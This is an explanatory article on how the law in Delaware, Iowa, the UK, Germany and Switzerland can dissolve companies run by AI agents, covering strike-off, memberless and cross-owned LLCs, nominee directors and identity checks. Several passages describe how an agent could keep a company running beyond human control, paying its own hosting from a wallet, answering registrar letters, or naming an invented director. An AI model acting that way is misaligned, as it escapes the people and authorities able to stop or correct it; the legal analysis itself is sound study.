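# How the law can end companies run by AI agents

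## What does ending a company involve, and which steps need a human?

When a company is legally ended, it stops trading, someone collects its assets and pays its debts, the owners receive whatever is left, and the company comes off the public register. The rules differ between countries and types of company, but nearly all of them assume that the owners who vote, the directors who sign documents, and the liquidator are people. The liquidator does the closing work and takes over the directors' powers until it is done.

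AI agents, programs that plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision, put that assumption in doubt. An AI-run company is one where these agents make the decisions in practice, even if its papers name a human. Many would be ordinary businesses with a lot of automation that the usual rules would close without much trouble. Others might have no director or owner who could answer a letter.

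### Why a company outlives its founders

A company is a legal entity, which means it can own property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. Founders create one by filing a document with a public official, who is the secretary of state in most US states and the registrar of companies at Companies House in the UK. The founders are generally not liable for the company's debts.

Many American businesses choose Delaware law. Under the Delaware Code's *Limited Liability Company Act*, a limited liability company (LLC) remains a separate legal entity until its certificate of formation, the document that created it, is cancelled. This separateness is why a founder's death does not end the company. Its owners, called members, can die, resign or go bankrupt, and the company continues as long as one member remains.

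Nearly every type of company can exist indefinitely by default, though few last very long. *Finite Ventures* (Schwartz, 2025), a study of companies with built-in end dates, compares the average corporate lifespan to a house pet's. Founders can also choose a fixed term. Venture capital funds typically run for ten years, and shell companies that raise money on a stock exchange to buy another business run for about two. An end date in the founding documents of an AI-run company would therefore not be unusual. Whether it would take effect without a human acting on it depends on the country.

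### Existence, money and software can end at different times

A company's legal existence, its assets and debts, and the software that runs it are separate, and ending one does not necessarily end the others.

Debts can survive the company. The Delaware Supreme Court's *Anderson v. Krafft-Murphy* (2013) concerned a plastering company that had installed sprayed asbestos and dissolved in 1999. According to the lawyers Stigi and Hill, the court held that Delaware's dissolution statute sets no general deadline for outsiders' claims, and that after winding up the company can act only through a court-appointed trustee or receiver. In the UK, when the registrar removes a company from the register, its bank account freezes and the balance passes to the Crown, but any liability of its directors and members continues under the *Companies Act 2006* as if the company still existed. A company can also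 lose all its assets and stay on the register.

The rules on ending companies deal with legal powers, property and debts, so it is harder to say where software fits. A British company in voluntary liquidation must stop doing business except where its winding up requires otherwise, but this duty binds the company and does not itself stop a program. The program keeps running until someone with access to the servers or accounts shuts it down, or until a hosting bill goes unpaid. An agent that holds the private key to a cryptocurrency wallet (the secret code that gives control of the money) could keep paying that bill itself. If the agent instead crashes permanently, the company still exists and owes its suppliers, but has nobody to make decisions.

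### Four ways an ending begins

The process of ending a company can start with a decision by its owners, an event named in the law or in the company's own rules, a court order, or an act of the registrar. The *Uniform Limited Liability Company Act* in the Iowa Code, Iowa's version of a model law for US states, lists all four in one section.

Owners vote on whether to end a company, and the required majority varies. Iowa requires the consent of every member of an LLC. Delaware's *Limited Liability Company Act* requires the consent of members who hold more than two-thirds of the interest in profits, unless the company's agreement sets another rule. Delaware's *General Corporation Law* requires a board resolution and then approval by a majority of the outstanding stock, but the board need not act if every stockholder entitled to vote consents in writing. UK owners pass a special resolution,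 which takes a three-quarters majority.

UK directors also have a cheaper route. A majority of them can ask the registrar to strike the company off, provided it has not traded in the previous three months, and applying too early is an offence. This condition could be awkward for an AI-run company because the three months cannot start until the software has stopped selling.

US and UK law differ most in how they treat events that end a company. In Delaware and Iowa, an LLC dissolves when an event named in its agreement happens, with no further vote. It also dissolves if it has no members. In Iowa this happens after ninety consecutive days without a member, while Delaware dissolves the LLC at once but allows ninety days, or another period set in the agreement, for a successor to step in with backdated effect. A Delaware corporation with an end date in its certificate of incorporation expires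 on that date, even if nobody files the certificate of dissolution that the law requires.

Under the *Insolvency Act 1986*, which covers England, Wales and Scotland, a company's articles may name a date or event on which the company is to end, but the owners must still pass a resolution at a general meeting. For example, a company's founding documents might say that it closes if it goes thirty days without a human director. That clause would dissolve a Delaware LLC by itself, but in a British company the owners would still have to vote, and the clause would have no effect if no owners were paying attention.

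Even the Delaware clause changes only the company's legal status. Someone still has to sell the assets, pay the creditors and turn off the agent.

Courts act when somebody asks them to, so it matters who may ask. In Iowa a member can apply to have a company dissolved on the ground that its activities are unlawful, that it can no longer practicably follow its own rules, or that those in control are acting fraudulently or oppressively. A Delaware LLC's members and managers can apply on the narrower ground that the business cannot practicably follow the company's agreement. Delaware's attorney general can ask the court to revoke a corporation's charter for abuse, misuse or nonuse of its powers, though not for nonuse in its first two years. UK law lets more outsiders apply, because a company's creditors can petition to wind it up.

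Registrars can dissolve a company that does not respond to them. In Iowa, the secretary of state signs and files a statement of administrative dissolution. The UK registrar can strike off a company that seems to have stopped operating, after two unanswered communications and a notice in the Gazette, the official newspaper for legal announcements. The Companies House guidance *Striking off or dissolving a limited company* (2025) lists having no directors as one reason to suspect that a company has stopped operating. If the company cannot be reached, the registrar may write to an officer or, if no officer is known, to the people who signed the company's founding memorandum.

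### The order of steps, and two meanings of "dissolution"

Dissolution comes first in the United States and last in the United Kingdom.

In the US, dissolution halts a company's ordinary business and starts the winding up, in which someone collects the assets, pays the debts and distributes the rest. The dissolved company still exists. Under the North Carolina General Statutes' *Effect of dissolution*, a typical state rule, a dissolved corporation keeps title to its property but may do only what the winding up calls for. Delaware gives its corporations three years after dissolution to wind up, and the court can extend the period.

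In the UK, a company is wound up before it is dissolved, and it keeps its legal powers until dissolution, when it ceases to exist. Once the winding up is finished, the liquidator sends a final account to the registrar, and under the *Insolvency Act 1986* the company dissolves three months after that account is registered. Anything it still owns then goes to the Crown. A dissolved Delaware corporation, by contrast, can still sell property and defend lawsuits.

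| Stage | Delaware LLC | British company, voluntary liquidation | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Members' vote, event in the agreement, loss of the last member, or court decree (this is dissolution) | Members' resolution, with a Gazette notice within 14 days | Owners or a judge; nobody, for an automatic US event |
| Taking charge | A manager; failing that, the members or someone they approve; or a trustee from the court | Liquidator | The manager, owner, trustee or liquidator |
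| Settling up | Creditors first, with provision for likely later claims, then members | Creditors first, then members | The same person, who needs the accounts, records and passwords |
| Closing papers | Certificate of cancellation | Liquidator's final account | An authorised signatory; the liquidator |
| Removal | When the cancellation takes effect | Three months after registration of the account (this is dissolution) | Nobody, unless someone asks for a delay |

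When the UK registrar strikes off a company, the process skips the middle steps in this table and goes straight from the Gazette notices to dissolution, with no liquidator and no settling of debts. A court-ordered winding up in England and Wales can also end early. The official receiver is a public official who, according to HMRC's *Company Taxation Manual*, serves as liquidator until someone else takes the post. The receiver can apply for early dissolution if the assets will not cover the costs and nothing needs further investigation. Creditors get at least 28 days' notice and can object.

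### What the human is there to do

Software could do much of the clerical work in the table, such as listing the creditors, drafting the notices and working out who gets what. The law requires a person at these steps mainly so that someone makes a judgement and takes responsibility for it.

In the UK, for example, owners who want to wind up a company under their own control need its directors to make a declaration of solvency first. The directors must declare that they have made a full inquiry into the company's affairs and believe that it can pay its debts, with interest, within a stated period of at most twelve months. A director who declares this without reasonable grounds risks imprisonment, and if the debts then go unpaid, the law presumes that the director had no such grounds. Someone who is a director of an AI-run company in name only would therefore be unwise to sign. Without the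 declaration, the liquidation becomes a creditors' voluntary winding up, even if the company can pay its debts.

Similarly, signing an LLC's certificate of cancellation in Delaware counts as an oath, under penalty of perjury, that the facts in it are true to the best of the signer's knowledge. If someone refuses or fails to sign, anyone harmed as a result can ask the Court of Chancery, the state's business court, to order that the certificate be signed, and the court can have the Secretary of State record one.

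Settling debts takes judgement too. A dissolved Delaware LLC must provide for claims that have not yet been made but are likely to surface within ten years, based on the facts known to it. A human manager would remember some of those facts. In an AI-run company, they may be recorded only in the agent's logs, which whoever takes charge would need to access and understand.

A company's registered agent, the person or firm officially named to receive its legal papers, passes documents on but makes no decisions. For a Delaware corporation, the agent's role ends when the certificate of dissolution takes effect, except for papers already received. Lawsuits then go to the Secretary of State, who forwards them to an address the company has given, using a delivery service that records the recipient's signature. This process delivers the papers but does not ensure that anyone reads them.

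### Three degrees of AI control

How much of this process still works depends on how far the humans have withdrawn. *Company Law and Autonomous Systems* (Bayern, Burri and colleagues, 2017) compares US, German, Swiss and UK law to see whether software could in effect inhabit a company. Its analysis suggests distinguishing three situations.

The mildest case is a company whose human directors use AI. They ask it for analysis and may follow its advice most of the time, but they can overrule it. Bayern and his co-authors worry that directors who consult AI can come to defer to it, much as drivers stop watching the road in a car that steers itself. Still, every step described above is available, because the directors know the business and can get into its accounts.

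An AI can also make a company's decisions behind a nominal human director. Swiss law requires a stock corporation to have at least one human director, but as Bayern and colleagues point out, software could take all the decisions if someone agreed to hold the post passively, for instance because the shareholder had promised to cover any liability. UK companies also need at least one human director, and German law allows only humans to direct its standard private company, the GmbH. The registrar then has someone to write to and a court has someone to question, but that person may not be able to hand over the passwords or say what the company owes. The register would not reveal the problem, because a director who runs the business and one who has never looked at it appear there in the same way, and a company can change from one situation to the other without filing anything.

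The most extreme case is a company with no human director, manager or member. One proposed way to create one is the memberless LLC, in which the sole owner writes an agreement that adopts the software's decisions as the company's own and then withdraws. Such a company has no human to vote to end it, apply for strike-off or declare it solvent, so it can end only through an automatic event or action by the registrar or the courts.

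In Delaware, an LLC dissolves when it loses its last member unless someone takes the member's place, so a company run by an AI agent may already have dissolved. The agent can keep trading anyway, and the statute gives little guidance on who should step in. After dissolution but before the LLC's certificate is cancelled, only a member, a manager, or a member's personal representative or assignee can ask the Court of Chancery to take over the winding up. Creditors can ask for a receiver under a separate section, but only after the certificate is cancelled. Cancellation normally follows winding up, which nobody has begun in this company.

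## Can a company exist today with no human in charge?

In parts of the United States, a founder could probably set up a company with no human owner or manager. This argument relies on the wording of statutes, and critics doubt that judges would accept it. Britain, Germany and Switzerland require a human director, so the closest realistic equivalent there is a company whose director does nothing.

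### Four steps to a company without people

The best-known technique uses the LLC, because its members can settle almost everything about how it is run in a private contract called the operating agreement. The law professor Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out four steps:

1. The founder creates an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder has the LLC adopt an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a particular program decides.
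3. The founder transfers to the LLC any hardware the program depends on and any intellectual property rights in it.
4. The founder withdraws, which leaves the LLC with no members.

The program does not become a legal person, and does not need to, because the LLC already is one. The second step rests on what Bayern and colleagues call the algorithm-agreement equivalence principle, which holds that an operating agreement can adopt the state or actions of any physical system as the acts of the company. One of their examples is an online storage service that automatically takes payment in cryptocurrency, rents space from providers such as Amazon and retrieves customers' files. Under the principle, the company makes a contract when the program accepts an order.

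None of this requires advanced AI. Bayern thinks a simple automated escrow agent would be enough, as long as the company can respond to a lawsuit, because a defendant that doesn't respond can lose by default. The founder could hire a lawyer in advance whose only power is to defend the company in court. That lawyer might be the only human a creditor could reach, and would have no authority to close the business.

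The first three steps cause little trouble. The legal scholar Lauren Scholz argues that contracts that defer to algorithms may be too vague to enforce. Bayern replies that courts uphold much vaguer agreements and that a founder can add as much detail as needed. The main dispute is over the fourth step.

### What the statutes do when the last member leaves

Iowa's ninety-day limit on an LLC without members comes from the uniform LLC act. Bayern argues that the operating agreement can change the limit. The act lists the dissolution rules that an agreement cannot alter, and the ninety-day rule is not among them. The official comment on the 2013 revision supports this, since it treats only dissolution by a court or by the registrar as mandatory. If he is right, an agreement could replace ninety days with ninety years. States edit the uniform act when they adopt it, though, so a founder would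 have to check the local version.

New York lets an LLC exist without members for 180 days, or for whatever period its agreement sets, according to Bayern and colleagues. Virginia's statute had no default time limit when Bayern wrote in 2019.

In Delaware, a company that has lost its last member survives only if a new one joins. The state allows ninety days for this, and the company's agreement can extend that period. But even if the agreement allowed fifty years, the company would count as dissolved unless a new member eventually joined. The new member need not be human, however. LoPucki (2018) points out in *Algorithmic Entities* that Delaware lets one company be a member of another, so the agreement could perhaps name an existing company as the successor.

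An LLC that misses the deadline still exists until it has been wound up. Bayern argues that this supports his case, because winding up can take years, people who are not members can carry it out, and a program could control the company at least for that purpose. But a program that kept taking new customers would probably exceed the powers of a dissolved company, even if nobody was there to object. Bayern and colleagues acknowledge that they would be applying rules designed for a temporary situation to an indefinite one, and that this leaves unclear which new contracts such a company could make.

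### Would a court accept a company with no members?

Scherer (2018), in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues*, doubted that a company could exist with no human in charge. By Bayern's account, Scherer relied heavily on definitions. New York's statute defines an LLC as an organisation of one or more persons, so an LLC that lost its last member would stop being an LLC. The uniform act assumes that either members or managers run the company, which seems to leave no room for one with neither. Scherer also noticed that New York's statute refers to managers as "him" and "her", and took this as a sign that the legislature meant humans to have ultimate control.

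Bayern responds using the same statutes. New York's definition applies unless the context requires otherwise, and another section expressly allows an LLC to have no members for a time. The uniform act defines a member-managed company as one that is not manager-managed, so every LLC is one or the other, even if it has no members. He also argues that the pronouns don't require a human manager, since companies have managed other companies in New York for decades.

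Bayern has the stronger argument on the wording of the statutes. Several plainly allow an LLC with no members, and the uniform act lets founders register one before anybody has joined and keep it until they need it. But such a shelf company is expected to get a first owner, and a company whose only owner has died is expected to pass to an heir. The technique works only if the law also allows a company that nobody is expected to own. Bayern can point to no provision that clearly approves this, only to the lack of a rule against it and the general policy of letting people write their own terms for an LLC.

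Scherer objects more broadly that the result is absurd and that courts would refuse to read the statutes that way. Bayern asks how the question would ever reach a judge. Suppose a robot uses its LLC to buy a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours find out who owns it and sue. It is hard to name a legal wrong they have suffered, or to see what good a court would do by reversing the sale.

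This is probably right about the neighbours, but a court would have options besides reversing the sale. If it found that the LLC had dissolved, the purchase could stand while someone wound the company up, sold the house and paid the debts. It would be harder to decide who should get the money left over, since the company has no members.

### Owners that cannot interfere

LoPucki questions whether New York's statute or the uniform act lets an LLC exist without members, but thinks this hardly matters because Bayern's second technique avoids the problem. The founder creates two LLCs, makes each a member of the other and then withdraws from both. Each company now has one member, so the rules for LLCs without members never apply. Delaware's corporation statute stops a corporation from voting its own shares through a subsidiary it controls, but the typical LLC statute has no such ban.

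This is a serious weakness in the no-member rule as a way of ending AI-run companies. The rule would end a company whose founder died without making plans, but not one whose founder had paid for a second registration.

A founder can also keep human members but make them powerless. Bayern imagines an LLC with a thousand members, chosen largely at random and paid a small sum each, whose agreement requires 990 of them to approve any new decision. Twenty of them are paid more to vote no every time. Four people who support the project could get much the same result with a unanimity rule and a contract not to seek dissolution. A member could still ask a court to dissolve the company because of the deadlock, but courts rarely agree.

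If the founder stayed on as sole member, the software would have much less protection. By default, the founder could rewrite the agreement at any time and take the profits. The company would also be far easier to close, since the founder could decide to do it alone.

### Corporations, partnerships and hired directors

Corporations normally have a board of human directors, but Delaware's corporation statute allows the certificate of incorporation to provide otherwise. LoPucki tested this by forming BA 230 Corporation, whose certificate states that it has no board and that an LLC manages it. Delaware accepted the filing, which shows that the filing office will not necessarily stop such a company, although accepting a certificate is not a ruling that every clause in it is valid.

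Similar gaps exist elsewhere in US law. Under the Model Business Corporation Act, a template for state corporation statutes, shareholders can agree to have no board, and a sole shareholder can decide this alone. Partnerships need partners, but the partners can be companies. LoPucki concludes that software could lawfully have exclusive control of most types of legal entity, in the US and in most other countries. He considers this dangerous because a company with no human controller has nobody to imprison or shame and is easy to copy.

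Where the law requires a human director, founders can hire one. LoPucki cites press reports of two people who were each listed as a director of more than 4,000 companies, and sample contracts under which a hired director follows instructions and resigns on request. The law still requires these directors to act in the company's interests, but that has not stopped people from selling the service. A program that controlled the shares could presumably hire directors the same way and replace any who refused to cooperate.

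### Britain, Germany and Switzerland

LoPucki also examined eight places outside the US, choosing the type of entity most open to control by software in each. All eight required an owner when the entity was formed, but the owner could be another company. The table gives the rules as they stood in 2018.

| Type of entity | Can two of them own each other? | Human the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| Cayman Islands LLC | Yes | None |
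| Ras Al Khaimah (UAE) offshore company | Weak prohibition | None |
| UK company | No | One director |
| Chinese LLC | Yes | One director and one supervisor |
| German GmbH | Yes | One director |
| Japanese LLC | Yes | A representative |
| Indian limited liability partnership | Yes | Two designated partners |
| Swiss LLC | No | A managing director |

LoPucki points out that two companies could sit on a UK company's board and outvote its human director. Parliament passed a ban on corporate directors in 2015, but it was not yet in force when Bayern and colleagues wrote in 2017.

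They see more promise in the limited liability partnership (LLP), a British form of business that needs no board. An LLP must have at least two members, and both can be companies. These companies could agree that the LLP will follow a program's decisions. A British company needs a human director, so both members would have to be foreign companies for the structure to have no people in it.

More speculatively, both members could withdraw at the same moment. A member who knowingly carries on alone for more than six months becomes personally liable, but in this case no member would be left to pay. No rule closes the LLP automatically, though Bayern and colleagues do not expect this arrangement to be stable. A creditor could ask a court to wind up the LLP even if it was solvent, and the registrar could eventually strike it off for not filing accounts, because a member must approve them.

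A German GmbH can lose its only owner by acquiring all of its own shares, for instance by inheriting them. Scholars have argued about the resulting *Kein-Mann-GmbH*, or "no-man company", since 1915. The prevailing view is that it can exist only for a transitional period before dissolution. Supporters of that view disagree about whether dissolution begins automatically or a temporary director has to start it. If a director has to start it, a company run by software might never be dissolved.

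One traditional objection to the ownerless GmbH is that it has nobody to make decisions. Bayern and colleagues note that software could make them, but the law allows only humans to direct a GmbH. Some lawyers argue that this restriction is unconstitutional, though in 2016 the Constitutional Court found that a similar one did not violate companies' rights.

Swiss law blocks most of these routes. A stock corporation or LLC cannot own all of its own shares, either directly or through a subsidiary. Its human director can leave daily business to software but keeps certain duties, including overall supervision. According to Bayern and colleagues, Swiss courts might treat handing management to a program as unlawful delegation, which would make the director liable for the program's decisions as if they were the director's own.

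A Swiss foundation has no members. It is a fund dedicated to a purpose, and it could run an automated service for the public. But its board needs at least three human trustees, and a public authority supervises it permanently. Keeping a program running purely for its own sake might not be a valid purpose, because no person or group would benefit.

### Do state laws against AI personhood reach these companies?

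Several US states have passed laws to keep AI from becoming a legal person. Idaho passed the first in 2022, banning personhood for AI, animals, inanimate objects and elements of the environment (Liebman 2026, *Legislating Nonpersonhood*). Utah's 2024 law forbids government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI. In April 2026 Tennessee excluded AI, algorithms, software, hardware and machines from the definition of "person" in its code, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy.

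Tony Rost's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) also counts North Dakota's 2023 law. But Liebman explains that legislators removed the prohibition before passing the bill and kept only a general definition of "person".

The laws in Idaho, Utah and Tennessee do not appear to apply to a company that AI merely controls. They deny legal status to the AI, but in Bayern's technique the company has legal status and the AI does not need it. Liebman notes that Idaho and Utah left corporate personhood intact. Tennessee's definition could still prevent anyone from appointing a program as a member or manager of an LLC where a statute allows only a "person" to hold those positions. But an agreement can adopt a program's decisions without appointing it to any position.

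The legal scholar Linda Halsey, whom Liebman cites, reads the laws more broadly. She has urged Idaho to repeal its ban, arguing that it conflicts with the corporate personhood of companies operated through AI. A judge who agreed that the two conflict might treat such a company as a disguised form of AI personhood. The judge would then have to decide how much automation the ban allows, since ordinary companies already let software accept orders and set prices.

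Legislators backing bills against AI personhood have mostly been concerned with companies that use AI as an excuse, and those companies still have people running them. Oklahoma's House passed one such bill in March 2026 by 94 votes to 2. Its sponsor, Cody Maynard, wanted to prevent businesses from blaming AI for accidents such as self-driving car crashes, according to Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026).

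Bills pending in Ohio and Missouri in June 2026 would go further. The Ohio bill, as introduced, would bar AI systems from serving as officers, directors or managers, or in similar roles, and would void any such appointment. The Missouri bill, in the state's House, would also bar AI from these positions. A court might decide that "similar role" covers a program whose decisions an operating agreement adopts. Even then, the company would not dissolve, but would stay on the register with nobody entitled to act for it, which would make it harder to close in an orderly way. An Ohio law would also not normally govern the internal management of an LLC formed in another state.

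The Ohio bill would also make human owners or developers responsible for harm that an AI causes, according to Fox News' *Ohio lawmaker proposes comprehensive ban on marrying AI systems*. This part could be more useful, because someone injured by a company with no owner could at least pursue the developer.

The law firm Trowers & Hamlins reported in June 2026 that English law does not recognise AI as a legal person and that Parliament was not considering any proposal to change this. It also reported that Argentina's government had introduced a bill for companies with no human shareholders.

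Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, argues that states could give AI legal personality but should not do so now, partly because companies are groups of humans whose decisions people can ultimately trace to someone. A company built by Bayern's method would be an exception, and it would need no new law on AI personality.

### Has anyone done it?

No one has proven that any business trading in 2025 or 2026 had no human behind it. The Tennessee bill's sponsors justified it partly by pointing to companies, including a major international one, that had appointed AI-powered robots as chief executives (Tennessee House Republicans, *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths*, 2026). These appointments are weak evidence that no human was in charge, because a chief executive normally works under a board elected by shareholders. BA 230 Corporation had no directors,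 but it had a human behind it, the law professor who formed it.

The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that none exists, because a company with no human in charge would look much like any other small company with an unresponsive owner. Under the uniform act, an LLC files a short certificate with its name, address and registered agent, and keeps its operating agreement private. LoPucki argues that governments, particularly in the US, cannot tell who controls the companies they register. Bayern notes that a founder could also name a false member. To prove that no human was in charge, somebody would have to obtain the operating agreement and show that nobody was secretly running the company.

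## Can a registrar remove an AI-run company without its cooperation?

A registrar can remove a company that stops responding, without finding out whether a human was ever in charge of it. This works much less well against a company whose software keeps filing the forms and paying the fees, because registrars find inactive companies mostly by looking for missing paperwork.

### How strike-off works in the UK

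Registrars once struck a company off by drawing a line through its entry in a ledger, according to Companies House's *Incorporated companies in the UK July to September 2025* (2025). The register is now digital, but striking a company off still consists of letters and waiting periods.

Under section 1000 of the *Companies Act 2006*, a registrar who has reasonable cause to believe that a company is not carrying on business may write to ask whether it is. The suspicion often comes from missing accounts or a missing confirmation statement, the yearly filing in which a company confirms that its details on the register are correct. If the company does not answer within 14 days, the registrar must send a second letter within the next 14 days, warning that a notice will appear in the Gazette. After another 14 days without an answer, the registrar may publish the notice, and two months later may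 strike the company off unless it has shown a reason not to. The company ceases to exist when a further notice appears in the Gazette.

The second letter is the only compulsory step. The registrar decides whether to send the first letter, publish the notice and strike the company off. The section therefore does not guarantee that a silent company will be removed, though removal is likely.

The company can stop the process by answering the letters and sending in its overdue documents. Objections from other people can stop it too. According to the guidance *Striking off or dissolving a limited company*, any interested party can object after the first Gazette notice, as long as the objection arrives at least two weeks before the planned strike-off. Creditors have good reason to object, since after dissolution they would have to ask a court to restore the company before they could pursue it.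 If nobody manages the company, though, an objection keeps it on the register but it still cannot respond, so the creditor will probably have to go to court anyway.

Section 1001 deals with liquidations that have stalled. If no liquidator seems to be acting and the liquidator's returns have been missing for six months, the registrar must publish a two-month notice and can then strike the company off.

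A human director who wants to help can apply for voluntary strike-off, but this is risky in an AI-run company. The director must send a copy of the application to every creditor, employee and member within seven days of applying, and to anyone who becomes a creditor later. A director who has never looked at the accounts may not know who the creditors are. Failing to notify one is an offence, although a director who took all reasonable steps has a defence. Deliberately hiding the application carries up to seven years in prison. The director must also withdraw the application if the agent starts trading again.

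### From a missed filing to removal

Suppose the agent running a British company crashes in December 2026 and nobody notices. The company's next confirmation statement is due on 4 January 2027. The table assumes the registrar waits eight weeks before writing to the company and then moves quickly.

| Date in 2027 | What happens | What sets the date |
|---|---|---|
| 4 January | The filing deadline passes | The company's annual cycle |
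| 1 March | The registrar sends the first letter | The registrar's choice |
| 16 March | The registrar sends the second letter | At least 14 days of silence; 29 March at the latest |
| 6 April | The first Gazette notice appears | At least 14 more days of silence |
| 23 May | Last day for objections | Two weeks before the notice expires |
| 8 June | The registrar strikes the company off | Any time after the notice expires on 6 June |
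| About 15 June | The second Gazette notice appears and the company ceases to exist | Usually a week after strike-off |

The process takes a little over five months from the missed filing, and nobody at the company has to do anything. It could run the same way if the agent were still serving customers but ignoring the company's post. The missing filing would give the registrar grounds for suspicion, and if its letters went unanswered, it could remove the company.

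### Slower removal in the United States

Many states follow the Model Business Corporation Act, under which the secretary of state can dissolve a corporation administratively. The grounds include being 60 days late in paying a tax or filing an annual report, or going 60 days without a registered agent. The secretary of state sends a notice and, if the corporation has not fixed the problem within another 60 days, signs a certificate of dissolution. A corporation that missed its annual report could therefore be dissolved about four months after the deadline, but it would still have to wind up its affairs.

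Delaware uses its annual tax to remove companies. The Delaware Code's *Corporations subject to and exempt from franchise tax* requires a corporation to file a report and pay at least $175 by 1 March each year. If it does neither, the Secretary of State must send a warning by 30 November, and the charter becomes void the following 1 March. By 30 June the Governor issues a proclamation repealing the charters of all corporations on that year's list of defaulting corporations. Anyone who tries to use a corporation's powers after that risks a fine of up to $1,000 or a year in prison, though this would not deter a program as it can a human manager.

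Delaware gives LLCs much longer, cancelling an LLC's certificate of formation only after its annual tax has gone unpaid for three years, according to Counsel Stack's *Cancellation of certificate of formation or certificate of registered series*. The Delaware Code's *Construction and application of chapter and limited liability company agreement* sets the tax at $400, due on 1 June. An LLC that does not pay owes a $200 penalty and interest and loses its good standing, but it remains an LLC.

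If the business in the table had been a Delaware corporation, its charter would have become void on 1 March 2028. As a Delaware LLC, it would have lasted until 1 June 2030, nearly three years longer than the British company.

Losing good standing also makes an LLC harder to close properly. The Secretary of State refuses nearly all filings from an LLC that owes tax, including the certificate of cancellation, so a former manager who wanted to end the company would have to pay the overdue tax first. The state's attorney general can act sooner, but only through a court case. Once the tax is three months overdue, the attorney general can ask the Court of Chancery to stop the LLC from doing business.

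### How many companies disappear this way

Companies House's *Annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026) gives 787,261 company dissolutions in the UK for the year to March 2026, or about one for every seven companies on the register. There were 726,813 the year before.

The yearly total includes companies that applied to be struck off and companies that went through liquidation. Companies House's *Incorporated companies in the UK* (2026) gives the latest breakdown, for April to June 2026. Of the 156,515 companies dissolved in those three months, 80,643 had applied for strike-off and 8,057 had been in liquidation. The registrar removed the other 67,815, or 43%, on its own initiative. If that share held for the whole of the previous year, the registrar removed around 340,000 companies by compulsory strike-off. This estimate is rough, partly because Companies House paused some strike-offs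 after an outage of online services in June.

In the same quarter the registrar published first Gazette notices for 126,219 companies facing compulsory strike-off, almost twice the number it removed. Some of those companies will have avoided removal by sending in their documents, but the two figures cover different groups of companies, so they can't be used to calculate what share did.

Most of the companies removed were presumably small businesses whose owners had lost interest. An abandoned AI-run company would look the same to the registrar, and the same procedure would work on it.

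### A company that keeps its paperwork in order

A registrar has no reason to start removing a company if its AI agent files and pays on time, which isn't hard to do. A Delaware LLC needs little more each year than a registered agent and a $400 payment. A British company has to file accounts and a confirmation statement, which takes more work but is mostly routine.

The agent could also answer the registrar's letters. Under section 1000, the registrar can publish a Gazette notice only if the company does not reply or replies that it is not in business. A short reply saying that the company is trading would end that round. British companies must now give the registrar an email address, which Companies House uses to contact them about particular filings. An agent with access to the inbox could read and answer these messages without a human seeing them.

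Strike-off tends to remove AI-run companies whose software has crashed or run out of money. A company whose agent works well stays on the register, even if the company is cheating its customers. People are more likely to want that kind of company closed, but they need another legal ground to close it.

Some forms require a human, which makes them harder for an agent to file. A Delaware corporation's annual report must list its directors, and an officer or director must sign it. The company that LoPucki formed without a board would have had nobody to list as a director. It is unclear whether the state would accept the managing LLC's name instead. If it did not, the report would be incomplete, and a corporation that fails to file a complete report for a year loses its charter. An agent could invent a director. An officer or director who knowingly makes a false statement in the report commits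 perjury, but a corporation run entirely by software might have no officers or directors.

### Removing companies registered on false information

Since March 2025, the UK registrar has had a faster power that does not depend on missing paperwork. Section 1002A of the *Companies Act 2006* applies when the registrar has reasonable cause to believe that an application to register or restore a company contained materially false or misleading information. The registrar can strike the company off 28 days after publishing a single Gazette notice, without first writing to the company or suspecting that it has stopped trading. To stop the strike-off, the company has to produce evidence that the registrar had no reasonable cause for the belief.

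This power would work well against a founder who registered an AI-run company with an invented director. It would work less well if the director was a real person who had agreed to take the post and do nothing, since the name and the consent on the form would both be genuine. The registrar would then have to find something else false, such as a concealed owner. The power also does not cover changes made after registration, so a founder could truthfully register as the sole director, run the business for a year, and then leave every decision to an agent.

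Companies House has used the power sparingly. It put 920 companies on this faster path in the year to March 2026, and 183 reached the first Gazette notice between April and June.

The registrar has acted against many more companies over their addresses. A UK company's registered office must be somewhere that post would normally reach a person acting for the company. If it isn't, the registrar can replace it with a default address at Companies House, and the company then has 28 days to supply a proper address and evidence that it may use that address. *The Registered Office Address (Rectification of Register) Regulations 2024* allow the registrar to strike off a company that doesn't, after two months' notice. Companies House removed 151,000 registered office addresses in 2025–26. The National Crime Agency has reported that 11,500 companies were struck off within a year for breaking the registered-office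 rules, according to Mondaq, a legal news site.

Software does not need an office, so an AI-run company could easily lack a valid postal address. It could fix this by paying a firm to receive its post. The person who opened the letters would not need any say in the business.

### Can a registrar tell whether a human is there?

Until recently, Companies House did not verify the identities of the people named on its register. Since 18 November 2025, new directors have had to prove who they are, and existing directors had a year to do the same. The rule also covers members of LLPs and people with significant control, broadly anyone who holds more than a quarter of a company's shares or votes or otherwise controls it. By 11 November 2026, 88.1% of companies had met the requirements, according to ABC Money's *About 90% of live companies complete Companies House identity checks* (2026). Another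 11.4% were on a path to compliance or enforcement.

For a company with no human director, the main consequence is that it cannot file its confirmation statement, because all its directors must first be verified and an invented director cannot pass the check. Before the identity check, the registrar could not see that a company had no human director. Now such a company will eventually miss a filing, and the registrar can start the ordinary strike-off procedure.

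The company can keep doing business until the registrar acts. Gateley Legal's *Directors Prosecuted For Failing To Verify Their Identity* (2026) explains that an unverified director's acts for a company are generally still valid. The first prosecutions over identity verification ended in September 2026 with fines of between £80 and £307. One of the three people convicted had verified his own identity but had let an unverified co-director keep acting. These penalties require a real person to prosecute.

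Nominal directors are much harder to catch, because they can pass the identity check. According to Companies House (2025), most people can complete it for free in minutes with a passport or driving licence, and usually have to do it only once. The check shows that the director exists and is using their own name, but not whether they make any decisions.

People also sell their identities. In March 2026, four months after identity checks became compulsory, Companies House discovered that someone had used social media to target people in a Northern Irish community and paid them for their personal details, which were then used to set up fraudulent companies. Companies House then flagged every application from the area for extra checks. Someone willing to sell their details might also agree to complete the identity check, and the director would then appear genuine on the register.

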